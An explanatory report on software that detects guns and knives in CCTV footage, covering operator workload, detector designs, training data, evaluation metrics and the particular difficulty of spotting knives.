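# Automated detection of guns and knives in CCTV footage, and how disguised weapons can defeat it

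## What the systems are meant to do and how they are judged

Automated weapon detection software examines images from closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras and raises an alert when a gun or knife comes into view. Vendors sell it to schools, transit agencies and other sites. Its main component is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a label ("handgun", "knife") and a confidence score. The score, usually from 0 to 1, ranks how strongly the box matches the label. A box counts as a detection when its score is above a chosen threshold. A person may then check the image before the alert goes any further, a step known as human review.

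### One operator, many screens

The first argument for the software is that each control-room operator has many cameras to watch. In *Can CCTV Reliably Detect Gun Crime?*, Darker, Gale and colleagues (2007) surveyed four British control rooms, which had 2 operators for 31 cameras, 3 for 172, 8 for 199 and 5 for 240, or about 16 to 57 cameras per operator. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 control rooms with higher loads, from 27 to 520 cameras per operator.

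People cannot watch that many pictures well. In a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton, also described by Stainer and colleagues, viewers of prison cameras caught 83% of suspicious events on 4 monitors, 84% on 9 and only 64% on 16. The review *Human Factors of CCTV* reports that most of the literature sets the limit at 16 pictures per operator, but that the evidence is too thin to generalise from.

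People become less likely to notice a brief target the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on this decline. Darker and colleagues put the useful limit for watching at about an hour, far less than a shift.

In practice, operators guess where to look. Stainer and colleagues fitted eye trackers to two operators in a Scottish police control room that received about 100 camera feeds. Both spent more than 90% of their time looking at the single monitor in front of them, which they switched to places where they expected trouble, such as nightclubs at night. They hardly looked at the wall of screens. The sample was tiny, with only two people and an hour and a half of recording. The strategy is sensible, but it leaves most of the cameras unwatched at any given moment.

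Guns are also rare, so operators get little practice at spotting them. Darker and colleagues interviewed eight operators, and only two had ever spotted a gun crime themselves. Those two had spotted five between them, and they weren't looking for a gun in any of the five. In one case, the operator was following a young woman on camera in the early hours of the morning to check that she got home safely. A man walked up to her, drew a handgun from his waistband, held it to her head and hid it again "in an instant".

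Before designing the detector described in *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (2016), Grega, Matiolański and colleagues reviewed public recordings of real crimes. They found that the attacker keeps the weapon hidden most of the time, and that the footage is often blurred, badly exposed and low in resolution. Software does not tire, and with enough computing power it can examine every camera continuously, so it has a fair chance of catching the few seconds when a weapon is visible. But however accurate it is, it cannot detect the weapon before it appears. Darker and colleagues noted in 2007 that even a system that reliably spots the gun may, in many circumstances, leave the police little opportunity to intervene.

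### Weapons in view and weapons under clothing

This report covers software that looks for visible weapons through ordinary cameras. These cameras record the light that comes off surfaces, so they can't capture a pistol under a jacket, and further training can't help the software find it. Detecting a hidden weapon takes a different sensor. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* (Murugan, Badusha and colleagues, 2025) lists X-ray, infrared, millimetre-wave and terahertz imaging among the options.

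MEDUSA, a British project of the late 2000s with several police forces as partners, set out to find people carrying concealed guns on CCTV. The researchers planned to identify the cues that experienced operators pick up, consciously or not, and combine them with cues that a machine could learn from the same footage. UKRI's *MEDUSA Multi Environment Deployable Universal Software Application*, the official record of the grant, describes a narrower result, an algorithm that identified a person openly carrying a possible firearm. On mock footage, the algorithm compared favourably with CCTV operators.

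An experiment from the same project suggests why concealed weapons dropped out. In *Exploring Essential Skills of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale showed eight university staff staged clips of men carrying either a firearm or a harmless object, such as a two-litre bottle, either in plain view or hidden on the body. The viewers correctly identified more firearms and raised fewer false alarms when the object was in view. The sample was very small, though the direction of the effect is unsurprising.

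A weapon can be covered and still show its shape. In another of the five incidents that Darker and colleagues collected, a man was carrying what looked like a handgun inside a black bin liner, wrapped so tightly that the operator recognised the outline.

### From hand-made features to neural networks

In the first generation of detectors, programmers chose which image properties indicated a weapon. One method, the active appearance model, matches the image against a statistical template of the object. According to *Real-Time Abnormal Object Detection for Video Surveillance in Smart Cities*, this method needs a clear view and does badly on noisy images, so it is poorly suited to CCTV.

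Grega and colleagues, at AGH University in Kraków, built a knife detector that searched only the areas around human figures, because they reasoned that a knife is dangerous when somebody holds it. The detector cut those areas into small patches and summarised the edges in each patch (vertical, horizontal, the two diagonals, and edges with no clear direction) as 80 numbers. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then sorted the patches into knife and no knife. The team tested the detector by cross-validation on 12,899 patches, 3,559 of which showed a knife in a hand. It recognised 81% of the knife patches and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

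Pistols took a longer chain of steps:

1. Subtract the still background, so that only moving parts of the scene remain.
2. Trace the edges in what is left.
3. Slide a window across the image and shrink each sample to 40 by 30 pixels.
4. Compress the resulting 1,200 values to 560 and pass them to a small neural network, which proposes candidates.
5. Compare the shape of each candidate with a generic firearm shape.
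6. Raise an alarm only if the match persists over several frames in roughly the same place.

The researchers tried to detect one type of gun indoors, using films they shot with an actor because they could not find enough real footage. Lim, Al Jobayer and colleagues object in *Gun Detection in Surveillance Videos using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that such a pipeline is complex and needs tuning by hand for every new environment.

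The field turned to deep learning around the time Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) used a deep neural network to detect handguns in video, in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*. Such a network learns its own features from labelled images, so nobody has to specify what a blade's edge looks like. Neural networks dominate the 101 studies from 2016 to 2025 that Murugan and colleagues reviewed.

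### Right answers, wrong answers and the threshold

Murugan and colleagues found that those studies reported precision between 78% and 99.5% and recall between 83% and 97%. They also found inconsistent evaluation criteria and little real-world validation. The figures are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to know exactly what each one measures.

A true positive is a detection with a weapon in the box. A false positive is a detection without one; if it leads to an alert and no weapon is present, the result is a false alarm. A miss (or false negative) is a weapon in view that the system fails to report. Two ratios follow:

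- Precision is the share of detections that are correct: true positives divided by all detections.
- Recall is the share of weapons in view that the system detects: true positives divided by all weapons in view. Some papers call it sensitivity.

In a hypothetical set of test images containing 10 weapons, a detector produces 12 detections, 8 of them correct. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other 4 detections are false positives, and the detector misses 2 weapons. For simplicity, this example assumes that every detection raises an alert, so each false positive is a false alarm.

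Now move the threshold and leave the model alone. The figures in the table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Detections | Right | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 45% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds one more weapon but produces seven more false alarms. A vendor's figure of 90% recall is of little use to a buyer without the precision at the same threshold.

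Grega and colleagues faced this trade-off between false alarms and missed weapons. The first version of their pistol detector had a recall of 95%, counted frame by frame. On a gun-free film of 7,920 frames, its specificity (the share of weapon-free frames that pass without a detection) was 99.32%. That still meant about 50 false positives in roughly five and a half minutes of video, which the researchers judged unusable. They then required a match to persist for longer, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. False positives on the gun-free film fell to zero, but recall fell to 36%.

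They preferred the second version, arguing that an operator who gets too many alarms starts to ignore them. The prospective users they spoke to accepted some misses in exchange for fewer alarms. For knives, they also argued that low recall per frame does little harm, because a weapon visible for only a few seconds still appears in many frames. This is only partly convincing, because missed frames tend to come in runs. A bad angle or a dark corner lasts, so a weapon that is hard to make out in one frame is probably hard to make out in the next. Recall per frame is different from recall per incident, so a reader has to check which one a test reports.

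Precision also depends on how common weapons are in the test. Suppose the 4 false alarms at the middle threshold all came from weapon-free images. If the test had a hundred times as many of those images and the same rate of false alarms, there would be 400 false alarms. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would drop from 67% to 2%. Most real cameras will go for years without recording a drawn weapon, so precision on a test set full of guns is a poor guide to the share of real alerts that will be right.

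A correct detection also does not establish that anyone is in danger. Two of the five incidents in the British study involved young boys with what appeared to be BB guns or a plastic imitation. *Weapons visible in the crowd*, a Science in Poland article on Grega's project, gives the example of a festival with lancers in a historical re-enactment. In such a case the software can point to the right camera, but the operator has to interpret the scene.

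### Box overlap and average precision

Testers judge a system's box by comparing it with one that a person has drawn around the weapon. They score the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5, which two boxes of equal size still meet when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. If the requirement is 0.75, the shift can be at most a seventh of the width. A box that scores too low counts as a false positive, and unless another box fits, the weapon also counts as missed.

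The choice of IoU requirement can halve a detector's score. Lim and colleagues tested a gun detector on 45 frames of real crime footage. Its average precision was 44.2 with an IoU requirement of 0.5, and 20.2 with 0.75. The looser requirement is probably fairer for an alarm, since a guard needs to know that there is a gun in the corridor, even if the box is slightly off.

Average precision (AP) is a single score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision over all levels of recall, so the tester does not have to pick one threshold. To compute it, the tester sorts the detections from highest to lowest confidence score and goes down the list, noting the precision so far each time a new weapon is found. Weapons that are never found score zero. AP is the average of these values over all the weapons.

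In the example above, suppose the correct detections rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 18 among the 20. Precision is 100% at each of the first four, then 83%, 86%, 78%, 73% and 50% at the next five. The tenth weapon was missed, so it counts as zero. The AP is the average of these ten values, which is 77. Standard tests smooth the curve in slightly different ways, but the rounded result here is the same. A detector scores higher when it ranks real weapons above umbrellas and phones, but the score does not measure how many false alarms a site will get at the threshold it uses.

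Averages can also hide where a detector fails. When Lim and colleagues split their result by the size of the gun in the image, AP was about 72 for large guns and 18 for small ones. A gun at the far end of a car park would appear small. Mean average precision (mAP), which many papers report first, averages AP across types of object, so a detector with an AP of 90 on guns and 60 on knives has an mAP of 75.

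## How a detector finds a gun in a video frame

A weapon takes up very little of a surveillance picture. For *A deep-learning framework running on edge devices for handgun and knife detection* (2023), Berardini, Migliorelli and colleagues filmed 19 people taking turns to carry a handgun or a knife in a nearly empty room. The average weapon covered about 0.1% of the 1280 by 720 pixel frame, or roughly 30 by 30 pixels.

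### From pixels to boxes

Most detectors work on images of one fixed size, often 416 by 416 or 640 by 640 pixels, so the software first shrinks each frame, which makes the weapon smaller still. At 416 pixels, the 30-pixel weapon is only about 10 pixels wide. Some cameras record even smaller frames. The crime footage in *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a benchmark for handgun detection, is 320 by 240 pixels, and a handgun in it may be only a few pixels in size.

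The shrunken frame then goes through a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each slide small filters, often 3 by 3, over the output of the layer before. A filter produces a high number wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and colours. Later layers combine those responses into more complex patterns, most of which would mean nothing to a person. The result is a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, in which each cell summarises one patch of the frame.

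The detector produces candidate boxes from these grids. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, describe the process for YOLOv11, a recent model in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. YOLOv11 divides a 640-by-640-pixel frame into three grids: 80 by 80 cells for small objects, 40 by 40 for medium ones and 20 by 20 for large ones. That makes 8,400 cells, and each covers the objects whose centre falls inside it.

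The detector that Berardini and colleagues used, a variant of the older YOLOv4, outputs three candidate boxes per cell and seven numbers per box. The first four numbers give the box's position and size. The fifth is a score for whether the box contains any object, and the last two are scores for the labels "gun" and "knife". Detectors of this type usually multiply the object score by the label score to get a confidence score, so a box with 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "gun" has a confidence score of 0.72 for "gun".

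A detector's confidence score depends heavily on the network that extracts features from the image. Jadhav, Karekar and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection*, trained four detectors on the same weapon pictures, changing only this network. On one example image, three detectors scored the weapon at 0.81, 0.42 and 0.30, and the fourth found nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, only one would have reported it.

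A real gun usually produces high scores in several neighbouring cells, so the raw output contains many boxes around the same object. A routine called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence score.
2. Delete every other box with the same label that overlaps it by more than a set limit, measured by IoU.
3. Move to the highest-scoring box that remains, and repeat until none is left.

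The routine can delete a second pistol held right next to the first if the limit is too low, and it leaves duplicates in place if the limit is too high. The exact value may not matter much in practice. When Jadhav and colleagues varied the limit from 0.35 to 0.75, the mAP of their best detector stayed between 79.5 and 81.4.

Overlapping boxes can also be merged instead of deleted, with more weight given to boxes with higher scores. Merging the output of all four detectors this way raised the mAP to 83.8, a small gain for running four networks on every frame.

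### Two-stage and one-stage detectors

Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, first proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, without proposing regions first.

Two-stage detectors were once too slow for video. According to Olmos and colleagues, the original R-CNN took 40 seconds per image because it ran a network separately on each of about 2,000 regions. Fast R-CNN cut this to 2 seconds by sharing most of the computation between regions. Faster R-CNN used the network itself to find the regions, which cut the time to about 0.14 seconds, or 7 frames per second.

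Berardini and colleagues trained both two-stage and one-stage detectors on their staged footage. The results only partly support the usual view that two-stage detectors are more accurate, particularly on small objects, and one-stage detectors are faster. The AP figures below are averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a much stricter measure than AP at 0.5 alone. "Small" means a weapon with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels.

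| Detector | Input size | AP | AP, small weapons | Billion operations per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 1280 × 720 | 30.5 | 27.5 | 224 |
| Faster R-CNN | 640 × 640 | 15.8 | 10.2 | 100 |
| Faster R-CNN | 416 × 416 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 45 |
| YOLOv4 variant | 416 × 416 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 25 |
| YOLOv5 | 416 × 416 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 48 |

At 416 pixels, Faster R-CNN did slightly better than the YOLO models on small weapons and slightly worse overall, but none of the three would be useful at that size. Input size made far more difference than the type of detector. Faster R-CNN scored more than four times as high on the full frame as on the smallest input, but needed five times the computation. To judge whether a system can find a gun across a car park, a buyer should probably ask how many pixels of the gun reach the network before asking which network the system uses.

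### Training on a few thousand guns

VGG-16, the network that Olmos and colleagues used to extract features, has 144 million adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody has enough pictures of armed people to set that many weights from scratch. Developers therefore start with a network already trained on general photographs and train it further on images of weapons, a process called fine-tuning. The initial training usually uses ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, or COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have drawn boxes around the objects.

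Training means searching for weights w that make the following quantity small:

J(w) = (1/N) Σ L(f(w; xᵢ), yᵢ) + λR(w)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is the correct answer for it, and f(w; xᵢ) is the network's output. L is the penalty for the difference between the two, which the formula averages over N images. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training images. After each batch of images, the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers J. In fine-tuning, the weights start from their values in the general model. The last layers adapt to weapons, while the early layers change little because they detect simple features such as edges, which weapons share with other objects.

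Developers collect weapon pictures wherever they can find them. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, used three sources for training:

- 665 frames from the films that Grega and colleagues shot with an actor
- 952 frames from 12 YouTube clips, mostly of shooting practice
- 650 frames from the video game *Watch Dogs 2*, recorded by moving the game's camera in a full circle around an armed character

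They then added a mirror image of every frame. A game can easily produce frames from any viewpoint, but someone still has to label them by hand.

More training images do not always improve a gun detector. Salazar González and colleagues (2020) trained one on mixtures of real CCTV footage, synthetic images from the Unity game engine and web pictures collected by Olmos and colleagues. According to Berardini and colleagues, the synthetic images helped slightly, while the web pictures made the detector worse at finding small guns, probably because they look too different from CCTV footage. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues complain that most public gun collections show the weapon in profile, filling the picture, against a plain background. A gun on CCTV is small and often blurred, with a hand around part of it.

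Staged footage matches the camera and distance of real CCTV but has little variety. All 2,425 labelled frames in Berardini and colleagues' dataset show the same room. The team split the data by video so that nearly identical frames from one recording could not end up in both the training and test sets, but a detector could still learn that room's walls and lighting.

### The 2017 handgun detector

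Olmos and colleagues believed theirs was the first gun alarm built on a deep neural network. They started with a sliding window, in which a classifier labels one small rectangle of the picture at a time. To test it, they collected 304 images with pistols and 304 without.

The first attempt used 9,100 training images, many of them from gun catalogues, tutorials and advertisements, and its "gun" category included rifles, rocket launchers and tanks. The classifier recognised 32 of the 304 pistols and produced 191 false positives. The researchers blamed the variety of weapons and narrowed the task to pistols. They also added pictures of hands holding other objects, such as phones and pens, to the background category. The classifier then found 98 pistols, with 11 false positives.

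Most of those 11 occurred because nearly all the training pictures of pistols had a white background, and the classifier had learned to treat white as part of the pistol. The team responded by giving it more categories to tell apart, with 102 in the final version, including ants, beavers, chairs and aeroplanes. That version found 97 pistols, about a third, and produced 6 false positives.

The program was also slow, taking 1.5 seconds to scan a 640-by-360-pixel image. It moved a 160-by-120-pixel window across the image in steps of 60 pixels, which gave 45 positions.

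The team then trained Faster R-CNN on 3,000 new pictures of pistols in varied settings, with a box drawn around each pistol. It found all 304 test pistols, taking about 0.19 seconds per image, but also flagged 57 of the 304 gun-free images, nearly one in five. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which claims "zero false positives". Region proposals probably do beat sliding windows, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the training data also changed. The 102-category classifier had learned from only 200 pictures of pistols.

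The detector did much worse on video. Olmos and colleagues ran it on seven low-quality YouTube clips, six of them from movies such as *Pulp Fiction* and a James Bond film. Recall per clip ranged from 11% to 60%. Across all seven clips, it found 889 of the 1,923 pistols that a person could recognise, or 46%, with 91 false positives. It missed pistols that were moving fast, in the background or in dark, low-contrast frames.

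The best-known result of the paper, an alarm in 27 of 30 scenes, comes from the same clips. The alarm required five correct detections in a row, a rule applied after the detection step. The researchers chose the scenes and required, among other things, that the pistol be clearly visible. The test therefore shows that the system can raise an alarm under good conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. The reported delay of 0.2 seconds also looks optimistic. Five frames of ordinary video last about that long, but at 0.19 seconds of processing per frame, a live system on the same hardware would need close to a second.

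Berardini and colleagues later trained the same kind of detector on their own staged footage. Its AP was 28.2 at an IoU of 0.5 and 10.4 on the stricter average. They note that the gun was often the largest and only object in the foreground of the 2017 pictures.

### Teaching a detector what is harmless

The 57 false positives show why a detector must be trained on more than pictures of guns. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues expect phones, keys and wallets to be an important source of errors in real use, since people hold them much as they hold a small weapon. The standard remedy is to train the detector with hard negatives, pictures of harmless objects easily mistaken for a weapon. The pictures of hands holding phones and pens in the 2017 training set were an early example.

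The same group at the University of Granada extended the idea in 2020 and built a dataset of six kinds of hand-held object: pistol, knife, smartphone, banknote, purse and card. SCI2S's *Weapons detection for security and video surveillance*, the group's overview of its own work, describes a two-level method. A detector first picks out candidate regions, then simpler classifiers examine each region, each making one either-or decision. In one version, each classifier separates one object from all the others ("pistol or not?"), which takes six classifiers. In the other, each classifier separates one pair of objects ("pistol or smartphone?"), which takes fifteen. The method produced fewer false positives than a single detector trained on all six objects.

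A simpler way is to leave the harmless objects unlabelled. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) merged two public collections into 14,336 images. One of the collections was built around similar hand-held objects. They deleted the labels for smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards but kept the pictures, so any box the detector drew around a phone during training counted as an error. On test images from the same two collections, precision was 94.3% and recall 90.2%. They attribute the high precision partly to the unlabelled objects. This is plausible, but they did not report results for a weapon detector trained without those objects, so the size of the effect is unknown.

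A detector classifies a new object by its resemblance to training examples labelled as weapons or background, rather than by a definition of a weapon. If the training set contains hundreds of phones marked as background, the detector learns to treat phones as harmless. If the set contains no cordless drills or folding umbrellas, the detector may classify them either way. Whoever chooses the images therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which people the system will flag. Dumitru and Spînu put baseball bats in the weapon category with pistols and knives. That may suit a car park at night, but it would cause nuisance alerts beside a school's playing field.

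Training on hard negatives can also reduce recall. The more strongly a detector learns to classify a small dark object in a hand as a phone, the lower it may score a small dark pistol.

A detector learns much less from easy negatives, which are pictures with nothing that resembles a gun. Das and colleagues chose the "no gun" pictures for training their image classifier at random from general collections such as ImageNet. Few of those pictures are likely to show a person holding something that resembles a gun. In some frames, their finished system still mistook similar hand-held objects for guns.

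### Narrowing the search

Several designs focus the weapon search on the parts of the frame where a weapon is likely to be. Berardini and colleagues first ran a small, fast person detector on the whole frame. The software then cut a square around each person from the original image and passed only those squares to the weapon detector. Each square is much narrower than the full frame, so the weapon loses far fewer pixels when the image is resized.

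The system's average precision (AP) was 79.3, compared with 9.0 when the same weapon detector ran on the whole shrunken frame. The system processed 5.1 frames per second on a Jetson Nano, a cheap single-board computer. Using the larger network for both steps gave the same AP at 2.8 frames per second. Using the smaller network for both increased the speed to 13.6 frames per second but reduced the AP to 21.2.

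The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figure is doubtful. The researchers tested the method on seven staged videos, filmed in the same room as the training data. The overall AP of 79.3 is also hard to explain, because AP was about 50 for both small and medium weapons and the footage contained no large ones. The method also slows down as more people appear, because the second network runs once per person.

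Tiling follows the same principle without relying on a person detector. The software cuts the full-size frame into overlapping tiles and runs the detector on each one at or near its original resolution. The overlap keeps a gun on a boundary from being cut in half, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicate detections that the overlap creates. Covering a 1280 by 720 pixel frame with 416 by 416 tiles takes at least eight tiles, so the detector must run at least eight times per frame. Tiling also covers weapons that are not near a detected person, such as a rifle leaning against a wall. However, the detector spends most of its time on empty floor, and every extra tile adds another chance of a false positive.

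A detector can also use body posture. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues used OpenPose, a program that locates 25 points on each person's body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. Their system uses the elbows and wrists to locate the hands and cuts out a picture of each one. It also draws the body as a stick figure. To make people at different distances comparable, it measures each joint's position from the neck and divides by the distance from the neck to the lower spine. One branch of the network processes the picture of the hand, and another processes the half of the stick figure on that hand's side. The network then combines the two results into a single label, "handgun" or "no handgun".

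The table gives the AP on 300 YouTube images and on copies that the researchers darkened or shrank to simulate poor light and distance. The best earlier method in each row, by Salido and colleagues, also used posture, drawing the stick figures onto the frame before detection.

| Test images | YOLOv3 | Best earlier method | Hands only | Hands and posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.42 | 76.34 | 79.11 | 83.85 |
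| Darkened | 51.86 | 72.02 | 69.64 | 76.25 |
| Shrunk by half | 46.93 | 68.90 | 81.31 | 87.80 |

The gain over the best earlier method ranges from 4.23 points on the darkened images to 18.9 on the shrunken ones. Much of this gain comes from analysing the hands, and posture adds another 5 to 7 points. On unfamiliar CCTV images the methods ranked in the same order, but the full system's average precision (AP) was only 34.68.

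Two details of the test favour the method. The researchers imitated distance by shrinking sharp pictures and surrounding them with black, which is easier than real footage, where a person far from a cheap camera is also blurred. They also divided the overlap between two boxes by the area of the smaller box, instead of using IoU, so a large box around a hand gets a perfect score if the pistol is anywhere inside it. They scored every method they compared this way, but the scores are not comparable with IoU-based figures from other studies.

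Using posture also causes false detections. At a threshold of 0.5 on the original images, it raised recall from 74% to 84% but lowered precision from 97% to 92%. In one example, the system wrongly flagged a person whose stance and hand-held object together made them look like a shooter.

Das and colleagues narrowed the search in time instead. Their system first classifies a whole video clip as "gun" or "no gun", using a network that reads a sequence of frames. Only the "gun" clips go to YOLOv11, which locates the gun. On 104 staged clips, 50 of them without a gun, this raised AP from 81.2 to 85.7. With the lightest classifier, it also cut the processing time from 303 seconds to 200. It should save more time on a real camera, where almost no clips contain a gun.

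The risk is that a clip wrongly rejected at the first step never reaches the detector. Several versions of the classifier made no mistakes on the staged clips, so those clips barely test for that risk. On real crime footage, the best version had a recall of 96%, but the researchers had only 100 videos and used a quarter of them for testing, so the missing 4% is roughly one shooting.

### Passing detections to a vision-language model

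Some designs from 2026 add a vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in words. In principle, this model can describe a man buying a toy pistol or an officer with a holstered weapon, whereas a detector can only report a box labelled "gun".

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) describes a system that links a YOLOv8 detector to a vision-language model. YOLOv8 checks the live video for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods. When a detection passes the threshold, the system collects frames from about five seconds around it. The vision-language model quickly checks a few of those frames and, if they look suspicious, analyses the sequence in detail and writes a report. The system then grades the threat from low to critical and sends an alert.

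*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026), a paper about shoplifting, gives the clearest argument for this order. The first stage should have a low threshold, and the slower model should then remove the false triggers. According to the paper, the second stage takes 0.5 to 3 seconds per clip on a high-end graphics card. That is acceptable for an occasional check, but too slow for every frame from a hundred cameras.

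The second model can only reject detections, so it cannot recover a gun that the first one missed, and it lowers recall further whenever it rejects a real gun. If the detector finds 90% of the guns and the vision-language model confirms 95% of those, the two together find about 86%. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many false positives the second model removes, which Mandal and colleagues did not measure. They tested only the detector, whose AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 91.9 for guns and 78.5 for knives.

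*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on surveillance video, though for crime in general and without running a weapon detector first. Four fairly small models answered yes-or-no questions about one frame per second of footage, such as whether the frame showed a fight. The most reliable model flagged something in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. That may help an investigator with a backlog of recordings. But the main test collection consisted of crime footage, so the unflagged videos are a serious problem for a live gun alarm.

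The researchers warn that such models can give inconsistent answers, or describe things that are not there, when an image is ambiguous. Their system therefore sends every flagged frame to a person and raises no alert when the model's answer is unclear. That second rule would be risky in a weapon detector, because a small, blurred gun is the kind of object that produces an unclear answer. It would be safer to send those frames to a person as well, though this would give the reviewers more work.

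Other new systems don't use the extra model. *City Sentinel* (2026) uses separate YOLOv8 detectors for firearms and knives, which have APs of 84.6 and 88.9 respectively at an IoU of 0.5, and sends their detections straight to the operator's dashboard.

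## Why knives are harder than guns

Results from two 2026 systems conflict on whether knives are harder to detect than guns. Mandal and colleagues' system scored much higher on guns, while City Sentinel scored slightly higher on knives. There is good reason to expect knives to be harder, because a blade gives a detector less visual information, and even a correct detection doesn't show whether the person holding the knife is dangerous.

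### A thin, shiny object

A pistol seen from the side has a grip, a trigger guard and a barrel at an angle to the grip. A knife is little more than a long edge with a point. Grega and colleagues considered using keypoints in their knife detector. Keypoints are distinctive spots, such as corners, that software can find again in another picture. The software often found more keypoints around the knife than on it, so they dropped the idea.

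The blade is also narrow. Suppose a knife is 30 pixels long in a frame 1280 pixels wide, which is about the average weapon size in Berardini and colleagues' footage. If the blade is an eighth as wide as the knife is long, it is about 4 pixels across. Shrinking the frame to 416 pixels wide reduces that to about 1 pixel, and a little blur or compression can then merge the blade with the background.

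*Edge artificial intelligence and super-resolution for enhanced weapon detection in video surveillance* (Migliorelli, 2025) treats small size as the main obstacle to detecting both guns and knives. During training, the detector has an extra branch that learns to produce a higher-resolution picture, which trains the shared layers to preserve fine detail. This raised AP by 10.2 points across weapons. The detector runs without the branch after training, so it is no slower.

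The shape of the box around a knife depends on the knife's angle. If the 30-by-4-pixel knife points diagonally, its box is nearly square and about four-fifths background. If the knife is level, the box is only 4 pixels high, and a detector that places it 2 pixels too high gets an IoU of 0.33, which counts as a miss. The same error on a 30-by-20-pixel box, as a pistol might need, gives an IoU of 0.82. Some of the gap between guns and knives may therefore come from the scoring rule, which can count a knife as missed when the detector found it but drew the box slightly off.

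Steel also reflects light. According to SCI2S, reflections in medium to strong light blur a blade's outline so badly that detection becomes impossible. Grega and colleagues avoided colour features partly for this reason.

Knives also vary more than guns. Noever and Miller Noever (2020), in *Knife and Threat Detectors*, note that there is no uniform catalogue of knife models and that blades and handles differ in size, shape and texture. They limited their work to knives with blades longer than 8 inches. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, describe KnifeHunter, a database built with British police that contains 543 kinds of knife.

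KnifeHunter also gives an idea of how much angle and cover matter. An officer photographs a seized knife, and the software ranks catalogue pictures by similarity. Mustafa and Husain tested it with about 125,000 distracting images added to the catalogue. On 443 moderately difficult photographs, the mAP was 85.7. On 150 harder ones, with unusual angles, heavy cover, clutter or extreme lighting, it was 63.4. (This mAP scores the ranking of whole pictures, so it is not comparable with a detector's.)

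*Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle knife crime*, an article in a British police science magazine, reports a better result from a 2023 police trial of what appears to be an earlier version of the same system. Officers submitted 570 photographs, and the software correctly categorised 99.2% of the knives that were in its database. The article does not state how many of the 570 photographs showed such knives. The officers had also already found each knife and pointed a camera at it, whereas a CCTV detector has to find the knife itself.

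### Early knife detectors

Most methods designed specifically for knives are old. Noever and Miller Noever cite a 2011 detector that took 3 seconds to run, recognised only 45% of knives, and correctly identified 84% of the images without a knife.

Grega and colleagues did much better in 2016, with a detector that used edges to recognise 81% of knife patches. They also tried a texture descriptor, a set of 62 numbers describing how regular, coarse and directional a surface looks. It recognised only 53% and raised more false positives, so a knife's outline was apparently a better clue than its surface.

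The edge-based version was right on 91% of all patches, compared with 77% to 86% for three earlier methods on the same images. However, 72% of the patches contained no knife, so a program that never reported one would have scored 72%. The 5% false positive rate is per patch, so if the software examined 20 patches around a person, it would make about one false detection per frame. Grega and colleagues suggested raising the threshold. They tested the knife detector on cropped patches and the pistol detector on video, so their results can't show whether guns or knives are harder to detect.

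In 2019, researchers at the University of Granada tackled reflections with a method called DaCoLT ("Darkening and Contrast at Learning and Test stages"). The software darkens each picture and adjusts its contrast according to its brightness. It does this in both training and use, so that the detector learns from the same kind of picture it will later examine. In its overview of the method, SCI2S calls the results excellent but gives no figures. The approach is sensible where a blade's outline is faint, but if glare has already driven the camera's pixels to their maximum, the recording no longer contains the outline and darkening can't restore it.

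Pictures of knives usually show a hand as well, so a classifier may learn to recognise hands instead of knives. To address this, Noever and Miller Noever (2020) trained a small network with three labels: a knife, a hand without a knife, and neither. The training data included the knife patches from Grega and colleagues, an equal number without knives, and extra pictures of palms and fists from the web. The classifier was more than 95% accurate and took up less than 2.2 megabytes, small enough to run in a web browser.

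This accuracy is probably an overestimate. The patches came from video, and the paper describes an ordinary split of images into training and test sets, so nearly identical frames may have ended up in both. The extra images of hands also came from a different source than the knives, which gave the classifier an easy way to tell some of the hands from knives.

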